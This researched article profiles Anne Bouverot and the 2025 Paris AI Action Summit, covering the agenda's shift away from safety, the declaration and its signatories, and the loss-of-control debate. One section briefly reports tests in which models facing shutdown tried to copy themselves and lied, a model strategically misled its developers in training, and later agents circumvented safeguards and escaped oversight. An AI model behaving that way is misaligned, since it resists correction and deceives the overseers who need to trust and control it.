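# Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

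## Who Anne Bouverot is and how she was appointed

Anne Bouverot (born 1966) is a French engineer and former telecoms executive. In March 2024 President Emmanuel Macron asked her, as his unpaid special envoy, to organise the next in a series of international AI summits that Britain had begun the year before. France and India co-chaired this AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, at the end of what the French Foreign Ministry describes as nearly a week of events. Safety, the subject of the first summit, was one of five themes. Dozens of governments signed a non-binding declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Several initiatives started there, including a foundation for "public interest AI", and Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France.

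### The summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul

The summit series began at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), its aim was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The main concerns were misuse, such as terrorists getting help from AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control, in which an AI system could act in ways nobody can correct or stop.

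Twenty-eight countries, including France, agreed on a joint declaration on the first day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities", so the summit was not purely about danger. The declaration was not legally binding, and neither were the more practical results listed in a British ministerial statement of 9 November, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023). Leading AI companies had published their safety policies, with some encouragement from the British government, and Britain had launched what it called the world's first AI safety institute, a public body that tests models and researches their safety. A few companies also promised governments priority access to new models for safety testing before release.

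France's turn as host came out of the same meeting. The participants wanted the talks to continue, and the UK government announced then that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and France would host the next in-person summit a year after the meeting. The French summit took place after fifteen months. France therefore took over a process with a stated subject, which the British chair's statement called international collaboration on frontier AI safety.

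The Seoul summit, run jointly by South Korea and Britain, followed on 21 and 22 May 2024, when Bouverot was already working on the Paris summit. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a Seoul Declaration, committing to make their AI rules compatible, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU backed a longer statement on safety, innovation and inclusivity. The most important result for safety was that sixteen companies from the United States, China, France, Canada, South Korea and elsewhere signed voluntary commitments to identify, assess and manage the risks of their systems. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. The organisers had also dropped the word "safety" from the summit's name, some time before the French chose a name for theirs.

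### From a doctorate in AI to the GSMA and Morpho

Bouverot completed a doctorate in AI at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris in 1991, then left the field because she did not expect it to affect society any time soon, a prediction she has since joked about. According to *Anne Bouverot*, a World Economic Forum biography from her time as envoy, she spent the first twenty years of her career at the telecoms group Orange. In 2011 she became director general of the GSMA, the worldwide association of mobile operators, which was the job most similar to her role as envoy. The association promotes common standards among competing companies in many countries but cannot impose them as a state could. Bouverot has described the post as ostensibly about telecommunications but also about diplomacy.

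From 2015 she ran Morpho, a French company that sold biometrics (such as facial recognition) and cryptography to governments and businesses. It had about 8,600 staff in 55 countries, and its owner sold it in 2017. She came back to AI through philanthropy when she and Tanya Perelmuter founded the Fondation Abeona, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. The Paris Peace Forum's *Anne Bouverot* dates this to 2017, other accounts to 2018. The foundation set up a chair in AI and social justice at the ENS, with the researcher Kate Crawford as its first guest. It also helped launch an online course on the risks and opportunities of AI that more than 300,000 people have taken. Bouverot has chaired the board of the ENS since July 2022.

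While she was envoy, she also advised "a number of public and private technology companies and scale ups", according to both biographies, which do not name the companies. Other published accounts list posts she took up before the appointment, including chair of the telecoms-mast operator Cellnex (from spring 2023), chair of the visual-effects company Technicolor Creative Studios, board member at the cryptocurrency-security firm Ledger and adviser to the investment firm TowerBrook. These accounts mostly give start dates but no end dates, so they do not show which posts she still held in February 2025.

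### The AI Commission and its report

In September 2023 the French government, then under Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne, set up an expert committee on AI and appointed Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion to chair it. They presented the committee's report to Macron on 13 March 2024 (Sorbonne University, *Report proposed by the government's AI commission*, 2024). The report is the closest thing to a programme that Bouverot had signed before she became envoy.

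The French Artificial Intelligence Commission had fifteen members, including its chairs. Among them were Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French start-up Mistral AI; Cédric O, a former digital minister; and the trade unionist Franca Salis-Madinier. Members sat in a personal capacity, met weekly, heard some 600 people and drew on an online consultation with 7,000 contributors. The commission's 2024 report, *AI: Our Ambition for France*, contains 25 recommendations. The members gave the text their "general approval", but it represents a majority consensus, so not every sentence in it is necessarily Bouverot's own opinion.

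The commission's report explicitly asks for €5 billion of public money a year for five years, though secondary accounts differ on the amount. The costed table at the end totals €27 billion over the whole period. Aghion gave members of parliament the same annual figure on 26 March 2024, in a hearing transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), and compared it with roughly €3 billion over eight years under the existing strategy. These figures are easily confused with the €10 billion for a "France & AI" investment fund, of which Aghion expected €3 billion to be public. The biggest item in the table is €7.7 billion for a European AI chip industry, followed by €5.5 billion for digital public services. The plan was mainly an industrial and social one for France, and only about one per cent of the total was for governance at all levels, French,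 European and global.

On the dangers of AI, the commissioners sorted the risks into three groups: imperfection (errors, bias), malicious use, and "systemic" risks to society as a whole. Their answer to the question of whether people should fear AI is no, with vigilance. Today's AI, they wrote in March 2024, would not bring about the end of humanity, and generative models did not seem to make biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search did, a judgement for which they cited a RAND study of the models then available. An existential threat was "still hypothetical" and might never materialise, so it could not be the be-all and end-all of policy. But they added that the prospect did call for vigilance, and that France needed the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems so as to see new risks coming. (Their treatment of the other side is a little careless. They describe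 the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and then footnote a different document, the open letter that called for a pause in AI development.)

The commissioners were clearly more worried about concentration of power. One American company held 80% of the world market in the design of graphics processors, the chips on which AI models run. Three American companies took 80% of the growth in French spending on cloud services. The most promising developers of large models already had ties to these same companies, OpenAI to Microsoft and Anthropic to Amazon and Google. The commissioners wanted European competition law to consider the market share a company might gain in the future as well as its current share.

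Openness was the commissioners' main remedy besides competition law. An open model is one that outsiders can download, inspect, modify and share. The commissioners rightly treat openness as a matter of degree, since a developer may release a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) but keep the training data secret. They concluded that open models pose no significant additional risk. They noted that users can already get round some of the safeguards on closed models, and they found no evidence that open models pose greater biological or cyber risks. They accepted that open models make disinformation cheaper to produce, by 70% on one estimate, and non-consensual images easier to create. But models with those abilities were already widely available, so they argued that restricting new ones would not reduce the risk. They also saw benefits in openness, which lets third parties test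 models and new companies enter the market.

The weak step in the argument is the claim about circulation, which holds for abilities that open models already have but doesn't cover a future model with a new and more dangerous ability, whose weights nobody could recall after release. LeCun and Mensch also worked at Meta and Mistral, which the report names as companies that had partly opened their models, though those ties don't make the argument wrong.

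The commission counted at least fifty international initiatives on AI and found that none amounted to governance, because they were scattered and produced analysis and recommendations but no binding rules. It therefore recommended founding a World AI Organization at the summit France was to host. Under a treaty, the new body would set binding standards for AI systems and for how to audit them, assess the state of knowledge as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate, and choose priorities for projects of general interest. States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats, and researchers, companies, private organisations working in the general interest and local territories would share the other half. The commission also wanted an International Fund for Public Interest AI with about €500 million a year, and a "1% AI" scheme under which large investors in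 computing power would give 1% of it to developing countries.

They also outlined other topics the summit might cover: AI for the common good, an open ecosystem, the future of work, and making systems safe and secure through common standards and evaluation methods. All of this was in writing before Macron announced who would run the event.

### Did the commission dismiss the risks?

In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, Hadrien Pouget (2024) read the report as a guide to what France would do with its summit. Pouget, then an associate fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, noted that the person who had led the report was now organising the summit. He thought the commissioners largely dismissed frontier risks as hype and suggested that others were using those risks to justify barriers to entry, which would leave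 AI in the hands of the mostly American companies that already dominate it.

"Largely dismisses" is defensible. The commissioners' description of a bad future includes a weakened democracy, workers out of place among increasingly competent machines, and a few firms holding all the advanced technology, but not anyone losing control of an AI system. Their recommendation on evaluating AI, the one closest to the work of a safety institute, has a budget of €15 million over five years out of the €27 billion. But "hype" goes too far, because it implies that someone is exaggerating the danger, while "hypothetical" means only that the danger may never arrive. When the commissioners asked whether France should prepare for an AI smarter than humans, their answer began with "Yes". They expected machines to overtake people in more and more areas, gradually and on an uncertain timetable. Their chart of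 risks also includes "critical emergent behavior".

The text gives some support to the claim about barriers to entry. The commissioners clearly dislike calls for a registry of AI systems to limit their "proliferation", and they warn, in a passage about data protection, that restrictions can favour the few players able to bear the cost of regulation. In his most striking example, Pouget writes that the report calls an American executive order of October 2023, which included reporting duties for providers of computing power, an attempt to slow foreign AI development, ease economic espionage and reinforce American domination. In the English edition's box on that order, the commissioners impute no motive. They only describe the duty to declare large computing facilities and remark in a footnote that the thresholds are a poor measure of what a model can do. The suspicion Pouget describes fits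 the general tenor of the report, but he puts it much more bluntly than that passage does.

Bouverot's own words from the period are milder than either. At the hearing of 26 March she spoke of "reasoned optimism" and said that societies had noticed the risks of social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake with AI. She first named social and environmental risks. She regretted that the commission had not dealt better with AI's environmental impact, which she took up again as envoy. World governance of AI was the last of the seven priority recommendations she presented, and she called the coming French summit a possible opportunity to advance it.

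### The appointment

One of Macron's aides telephoned Bouverot one evening early in 2024, while she was finishing the report, and asked whether she would become the president's special envoy and lead the preparations for the summit. The post was unpaid. She accepted after some thought, and the news became public on 29 March, sixteen days after she and Aghion had delivered the report. If this order of events is right, she may well have known about the job when she told parliament that the summit was an opportunity.

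The post had a British precedent. Before Bletchley the UK government had appointed two "Prime Minister's Representatives", Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, to lead the talks with other countries and with experts. Bouverot's title was similarly narrow. The Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde, ouverte à la presse, sur le sommet de Paris*, the record of a session held five days before the summit opened, gives it as special envoy of the president "pour l'organisation de ce sommet", for the organisation of this summit. The wording made her responsible for preparing one event. It gave her no charge over French AI policy, which by the time of the summit had a minister of its own, Clara Chappaz. (The title later widened: the Tokyo Forum's *Anne Bouverot* lists her in 2026 as special envoy for artificial intelligence.)

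The summit's focus was still unsettled, at least in public. On 29 March, the French press presented her as the engineer who would lead an AI *safety* summit, the name Britain had used. When she appeared on the Washington AI Network podcast's *Episode 25* (2024) on 19 July, the host used both names, saying that France was preparing its own AI Safety Summit and that Bouverot would lead what the French were now calling an AI Action Summit.

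## How the summit moved from safety to "action"

Bouverot explained the new name in her July 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network. She said a focus on safety tends to become a focus on risks and so to "prevent people from being on the front foot". The word "action" was meant to show people, after two summits, that governments were "not just meeting to meet". The Seoul organisers had already dropped "safety" from their title.

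### Her statements from July 2024 to February 2025

In the same interview, she praised the earlier summits for securing voluntary commitments from companies, but she did not want more such commitments. When the host objected that "voluntary" basically means nobody is checking, Bouverot largely agreed. She proposed technical standards, with companies publishing how well they meet them. She compared testing a model to testing a medicine, which can be shown to work before anyone fully understands why. She said each country would keep its national-security tests private, but the results of other tests had to be public.

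That is a sensible response to unchecked promises, and on paper it is stricter than what was agreed in Seoul. But the tests she wanted published concerned privacy, speed and competence in a given language. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which was Bletchley's subject, would mostly be among those she was content to keep secret. She also saw the danger in particular uses of AI more than in the models. She said that chatbots were not critical systems and that strict procedures belonged in industries such as aviation when they adopted the technology. She doubted that talk of frontier models meant much to ordinary citizens and preferred to discuss cancer detection, education and climate.

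By December, Bouverot was giving risks and opportunities equal weight. In White House Correspondents Insider's *Anne Bouverot Interview* (2024), she says the name "action summit" reflects the wish to mitigate the risks and pursue the opportunities.

The Paris agenda did not mention the possibility that an AI system could escape human control. Asked about this in an interview in early February 2025, just before the summit, Bouverot said, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She said the Bletchley summit had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment", when ChatGPT was new, and that the global conversation had since moved on without any push from France.

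On 5 February she set out the economic side of the summit to the foreign affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale, saying that one clear aim was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She proposed a "third way", distinct from the American and Chinese ones, built on smaller, specialised open-source models, which therefore need less computing power and energy. She cited DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose cheap model had just unsettled financial markets, as an example of what open source can do for a newcomer, though she objected to the model's slanted answers on some political questions.

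Also at the hearing, Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry analyst speaking for himself, pointed out that DeepSeek had not published all its data and so was not purely open source. Benoît Tabaka of Google France said his company kept its most powerful model, Gemini, closed to control how people use it. Bouverot did not take up this safety argument against open release. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most cited researchers in the field, made a similar point on a panel in Paris that week. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, he said that open source makes the technology available to criminals, but conceded that problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT.

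The third way is a plausible strategy for a country with less computing power than its rivals. It does little about frontier risks, because the largest general-purpose models would still come mostly from American and Chinese companies.

Bouverot (2025), in *Bending AI development towards shared progress*, an article written for the summit, did list "a loss of control" among the concerns that AI raises, along with concentrations of power and the effects on jobs and the environment. This may not contradict the interview, because she went on to object to a revolution led by "a handful of tech giants" and could have meant that citizens and states might lose their say over the technology, rather than that a machine might escape its operators. The remedies she listed (open models, shared data, simpler European rules) fit the first meaning better. She also warned Europe against impeding AI "through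 excessive caution".

At the opening ceremony on 10 February, she said it was high time to "move from science fiction to the real world", as China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) reported. She had also used the phrase "science fiction" in the interview, at the parliamentary hearing and in her introduction to the press kit, with two rather different meanings. At the hearing, she used it to make the point that AI is an ordinary tool with advantages and drawbacks, which hardly anyone would dispute. In the interview, she used it to describe the mood of the discussions of catastrophe at Bletchley, and in doing so she was making a judgement about the evidence.

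### The five themes and who shaped them

The organisers divided the work into five themes and gave each its own envoy. The table is based on the summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

| Theme | Envoy | Main aims |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | A global platform for shared data, open models and other common resources |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Dialogue between employers and unions; a network of observatories to track AI's effects on jobs |
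| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Faster adoption, infrastructure, respect for copyright |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Open technical tools and common standards for safety and security |
| Global governance | Henri Verdier | A shared framework to coordinate existing initiatives |

In the governance group, which India co-chaired, the organisers held that "one single governance initiative is not the answer", although Bouverot's own commission had wanted the summit to found a World AI Organization. They argued for a wider conversation, saying that only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none.

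Safety was less prominent in the summit's overall objectives than in its themes. The French Foreign Ministry listed three objectives: access to "independent, safe and reliable AI", AI that does less harm to the environment, and effective and inclusive governance.

Many people besides Bouverot helped shape this programme. A steering committee with representatives of some 40 countries and international institutions, as well as academics, companies and civil society, met five times and set the general direction for the five groups. More than 700 people worked in the groups from the summer of 2024. The organisers also held five meetings with civil society, attended by over 500 organisations, and partner bodies ran a public consultation that drew several thousand contributions. Bouverot and the five envoys coordinated the groups, while French ministries, led by the Foreign Ministry, contributed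 to the content. Macron's editorial in the press kit gives much the same priorities as hers. She was clearly the agenda's coordinator and main public advocate, but the published record does not show who decided to make safety one of five themes.

The consultation supports one of the arguments Bouverot made on the Washington podcast, that people everywhere she travelled asked for access to computing power, data and practical training. Governments with no frontier AI developer of their own had good reason to put those things first.

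### What remained of safety

The most substantial safety work presented in Paris was the International AI Safety Report, which had begun at the Bletchley summit. Bengio led the report, which was published in January 2025 and synthesized research on advanced AI and its risks. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD backed it. Hürriyet Daily News' *International report warns against loss of control over AI* describes him presenting it at the ENS, the school whose board Bouverot chairs, as scientists gathered for the summit.

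Poupard's trust group brought together more than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies. Its planned results covered cybersecurity, malicious use and information manipulation. The week's programme also included a crisis exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security specialists were to work through cyber incidents involving AI systems. These are safety subjects, but they concern people attacking or misusing AI more than AI systems acting against their operators' wishes.

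The network of public safety institutes also continued. Neuillé (2025) noted in *From Safety To Action* that France announced its own equivalent, INESIA, a week before the summit. Bouverot had said in July that France wanted to continue working on testing and that her team was following the institutes' work.

The sixteen companies that signed the voluntary commitments in Seoul had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. These frameworks set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release or develop without further safeguards, and how the company will test for them. About ten of the sixteen had published one when the summit met, several of them only that month, and xAI's was a draft. The press kit had said the summit would "take stock" of existing commitments. But *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI,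 complains that the programme left out any follow-up from the companies. The Seoul deadline therefore passed without governments jointly asking who had met it. This is probably the clearest loss from the change of agenda, because a joint review would have taken only an afternoon and required no new promises.

### The dispute over the agenda

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, said that people concerned about safety believed it had been "downgraded". He thought this signalled that France meant to press ahead without putting obligations on companies. Bouverot replied that France was "broadening the conversation". Both descriptions of the programme are accurate. Safety had shrunk from the whole of a summit to a fifth of it, which is a downgrade even if nobody considered the subject less important.

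Russell's suspicion about motive is harder to settle. Neuillé recalls that France had tried with Germany and Italy to loosen the EU's AI Act, partly for the sake of Mistral, and Bouverot's article asked for simpler rules. But Neuillé also mentions that France addressed existential risks from AI in a joint declaration with China in May 2024, so the French state had not stopped discussing the subject. In *France's AI Action Summit*, the Washington think tank CSIS interprets "action" as adoption of AI, which fits most of what Bouverot said about it.

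Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thought the French were turning a safety summit into "a French industry fair". That was an exaggeration, given the consultations and the planned foundation for public interest AI, but the organisers were open about using the summit to promote France. Bouverot had told parliament that this was one of the aims, the programme included a business day at the start-up campus Station F, and the press kit has a page on the merits of French electricity for data centres.

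The best case for the new agenda came from researchers who study harms that AI already causes. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who had been at Bletchley, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, the platform for sharing open models, said that this concern had drowned out many others and that the rhetoric gave policymakers little they could do now. Biased systems and disinformation were hurting people in 2023, and two days of talks about hypothetical catastrophe did little to help them. This is a good argument for adding themes to the summit, but it does not by itself justify leaving loss of control off an agenda with five themes. Bengio, who said he embraced the French organisers' concern for poorer countries, saw no need to choose between that and addressing loss of control.

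A commentary in Tech Policy Press welcomed the summit as a chance to marginalise "the so-called existential risks" once and for all. eTrade for all published a milder defence that described a rebalancing of risks, and Bouverot's own position was closer to this one. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," she said in a report carried by The News. In the same report, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged France not to waste its chance to lead. The institute was backing a platform, launched on the eve of the summit, to map major AI risks and ways of dealing with them.

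Bengio and Bouverot disagreed most deeply about what to do when scientists are divided. Bengio accepted that expert opinion on loss of control varied widely. But because the harm could be so severe, he wanted governments to apply the precautionary principle and take preventive measures before the science is settled, as they have done with the environment and human cloning. Bouverot wanted to work "from the level of scientific consensus, whatever level of consensus is reached". Her approach keeps a summit from chasing every alarming claim, but it also leads to inaction on the questions that divide experts. If the harm is irreversible, agreement might come too late to help.

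Bouverot had more in common with Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, than either side's rhetoric suggests. He said that commitments without follow-up "might just be empty words", and she had told the Washington podcast much the same. He wanted more companies, particularly Chinese ones, to sign the Seoul commitments, and stronger ways of holding signatories to them. He also suggested tying help for poorer countries to good safety practice, which would have combined her main theme with his. She answered that there were "already quite a lot of commitments" and that Paris should make them compatible with each other and with regulation. Standards might eventually do what Anderljung asked, but they take years to write, and until then the Seoul commitments were the only ones that could be checked.

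### Was there "no evidence" of loss of control?

Bouverot's sentence can mean that no AI system in February 2025 could escape human control, or that nothing yet known gave reason to worry that one might. The International AI Safety Report supports the first claim, as it found broad agreement that existing general-purpose systems lacked the necessary capabilities. But it also found that experts differed greatly on the next several years, with some considering loss of control implausible and others considering it likely. That disagreement is hard to reconcile with the second claim.

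Two sets of tests from December 2024 are more direct evidence against it. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, tested leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown. Some tried to copy themselves to another server and sometimes lied when questioned about it. Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research found that a version of Anthropic's model Claude strategically misled its developers during training. Bengio read such results as signs of "emergent self-preservation goals".

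The researchers had designed these experiments to bring out such behaviour, and no system escaped human control. The results are evidence of a tendency, but loss of control also requires the ability to act on it despite people's attempts to intervene. Bouverot would therefore have been right to say that there was no known case of loss of control. Her claim that there was "no evidence of that risk" went further than the research allowed, and further than her own commission, which had called the existential threat hypothetical but asked for vigilance.

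By late 2026, evidence of AI misbehaviour no longer came only from experiments. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint appeal from September, refers to capable systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and exploiting vulnerabilities. That month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other American organisations wrote to the US Senate about a wave of incidents that summer involving several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). They also wrote about models that had escaped human oversight and even committed cybersecurity crimes.

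Escaping oversight for a time differs from a lasting loss of control, in which nobody can correct or stop the system again. The organisations' letter is weak evidence of how serious the incidents were, because it gives no details of any incident and the organisations were also arguing for binding federal standards. They complained that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. If they are right, the public record is incomplete. Bouverot could no longer call the worry science fiction, though she could still say, based on what is public, that no AI system has permanently escaped human control.

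The French presidency has changed its emphasis too. On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a separate document from the declaration of February 2025. He spoke of "real risks to our collective security", according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), includes loss of control among the risks that governments and companies should evaluate. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral promised mechanisms to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. They also acknowledged the danger that people could remove safeguards from models, but wanted to preserve the benefits of open models. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacks enforcement power, and it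 does rely on the kind of voluntary commitment that Bouverot had wanted to leave behind in 2024. The text lists the Seoul commitments among the earlier efforts it builds on, but not the AI Action Summit.

Bouverot does not seem to have publicly returned to her remark about evidence. In an October 2025 interview, Context's *Q&A*, she warned that AI could repeat the harm social media had done to children and said France planned to put the subject on the G7 agenda. Asked about the benefits and risks of the coming years, she named two challenges, adoption and sovereignty.

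## The Paris declaration and the refusal of the United States and the United Kingdom

The summit's main joint text was a non-binding, six-paragraph statement, which the Élysée published on 11 February 2025. The 27 EU governments had approved the wording several days earlier, and it changed little after that.

### How the text was made

A group led by Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, and Abhishek Singh, a senior official at India's electronics and IT ministry, did much of the preparatory work on governance. It met for seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, says the group aimed to map the whole field, from technical standards to ethics guidelines, to show gaps and overlaps. "Governance" here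 included codes of conduct, voluntary commitments and open standards as well as regulation.

The results were modest. The members listed important issues but reached no conclusion on how to make different countries' standards and policies work together. They never properly debated whether AI needs a designed system of governance, although the two co-chairs thought it clearly did. The group also compiled a review of existing initiatives from declarations by the organisations running them. Its rapporteurs felt they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check these, so they left the review with the group's members and the relevant UN officials instead of publishing it. Singh and Verdier do not say that the group drafted the summit declaration.

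The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments take joint decisions, opened a written procedure (a vote by correspondence) on 5 February, the day Bouverot spoke to the foreign affairs committee of the French parliament. The vote was on letting the European Commission endorse the declaration for the Union. After two extensions, it ended on the evening of 6 February with all delegations in favour, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025). Italy added a statement reserving its decision on whether to join the planned platform for public interest AI, because it did not yet have enough details about the platform.

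Bouverot's role in drafting the declaration is hard to determine. The text matches priorities she had voiced earlier: access to computing power, data and training, no new voluntary commitments from companies, and better coordination of existing efforts. But the other organisers wanted much the same, so the resemblance doesn't show that she wrote any of it. Her name does not appear in the Council papers or in the co-chairs' statement. No public account seems to identify who wrote the first draft or who negotiated with Washington and London.

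### The six paragraphs

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) begins with three principles: science, "solutions" with a focus on open AI models, and policy standards in line with international frameworks. The open models must comply with each country's rules, so a government can restrict them and still sign. A footnote limits the whole text to civil uses of AI. In the second paragraph, the participants call for safe and trustworthy AI based on human rights, and for help for developing countries to build their own capacity.

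The third paragraph is the longest. After a list of earlier international efforts come the six priorities:

- access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- innovation without market concentration;
- a good effect on work, labour markets and growth;
- sustainability "for people and the planet";
- international cooperation to coordinate governance.

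The declaration then lists three actions, though only the first is an action in the ordinary sense. Nine founding members (Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India) launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI. Most signatories took no part in founding it. The participants also discussed AI and energy, for the first time at one of these summits, and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. Finally, they recognised a need to better understand AI's effects on jobs through a network of observatories.

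In the fourth paragraph, on governance, the signatories call for a "global reflection" on questions including safety, linguistic diversity and consumer protection. They recommit to a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which the UN General Assembly had already agreed on in its Global Digital Compact. They do not mention the AI Commission's World AI Organization. The sixth paragraph lists coming events, including a summit in Kigali and the 2025 World AI Conference. It omits the next summit in the Bletchley series, though the Élysée announced at the close that India would host it.

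The fifth paragraph deals with safety in 69 words. The signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic usage, to note something is to acknowledge it without endorsing it. They also promise to continue work on transparency and to keep addressing the risks of AI "to information integrity", which is the only place the word "risks" appears in the declaration.

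This paragraph is word for word the same in the version that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). In that version, the participants said that they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", a reference to the project of Verdier and Singh's group. In the final text they only take note of discussions in international forums. This may be because the rapporteurs decided to withhold their review, but that is a guess. Otherwise the organisers only filled in the number of countries and added two footnotes, one listing the founding members and one linking the governance dialogues to an existing UN process on the information society. The organisers could therefore still edit the text after the EU had approved it, but they changed neither the safety paragraph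 nor the wording to which the Americans reportedly objected.

### The wording of the Bletchley Declaration

The Bletchley Declaration was far more specific about danger. It warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through intentional misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It listed cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. It gave the developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit harmful capabilities. Governments were to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and base their policies on it.

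The Paris declaration does not mention frontier models, loss of control, biotechnology or the responsibility of developers. Of the specific dangers named at Bletchley, only disinformation clearly reappears, under the name of information integrity.

A later text need not repeat an earlier one, and the signatories arguably left the Bletchley Declaration standing by commending Bletchley. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources took this view when it described the Paris statement as building on the two earlier ones. But fourteen of the countries that signed in Paris, including Mexico, South Africa and Thailand, had not joined the Bletchley Declaration directly or through the EU, and the Paris text gave them no account of the risks it was supposed to build on.

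### Who signed

Published counts of the signatories vary, partly because the Élysée issued two different lists dated 11 February. The English list has 73 entries, including organisations such as UNESCO, Sciences Po and Hugging Face. It has 58 entries for countries but names only 57, because Estonia appears twice, and it omits Cambodia. The French text, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists 58 countries, including Cambodia, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60 signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada published the same 60 names.

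The lower figures all follow from these lists. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* gives 57 states, and The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gives 58. Many reports give 61 countries, but CSIS uses 61 for countries and regional blocs together, one more than the official list. Climate Action reaches 63 by adding the EU and the African Union Commission to 61 countries, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64, including the same two bodies. These last two totals require three or four more countries than the list of 11 February contains. Late signatures would explain the difference, but the dated lists cannot confirm this.

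The 58 countries that signed the declaration include all 27 EU members, seven African states, Brazil, India and Indonesia. Six countries that had joined the Bletchley Declaration did not sign: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The absence of the last four attracted little attention.

China's signature surprised some observers, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025). It should not have surprised them much, since China had accepted the much sharper text at Bletchley. Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing told the summit that China was willing to work with other countries on AI security.

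### Britain's reasons

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but a spokesman for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". His full statement is in Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a copy of a report in The Times. The spokesman pointed out that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit the same day, and denied any concern about upsetting France.

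Anonymous accounts are less consistent. A person close to the British government called the wording "too restrictive", according to Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a copy of a Financial Times report. This seems hard to reconcile with the complaint that the text was too vague on governance, unless the complaints concerned different passages. Another British source told Reuters that Britain had been unable to amend some of the language, according to PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025).

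Many people suspected that Britain simply wanted to stay close to Washington. Tasioulas and colleagues thought its refusal reflected both alignment with the United States and a preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, found it hard to identify anything in the text that the government disagreed with. But Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said that week that Britain would go ahead with mandatory safety testing covering American companies and would not soften its online safety rules to please Washington. Britain's stated concern about national security is at least plausible, because its own summit had focused on such concerns. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits the official explanation and the suspicion about Washington equally well.

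### Vance's speech and the American refusal

The United States gave no explicit reason, as Davies, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, noted. Most explanations therefore start from the speech that Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit on 11 February, three weeks after the Trump administration took office. He had not come to talk about AI safety, he said, but about "AI opportunity". The transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) has him making four points:

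- American AI should remain the world's "gold standard" and other countries' preferred choice.
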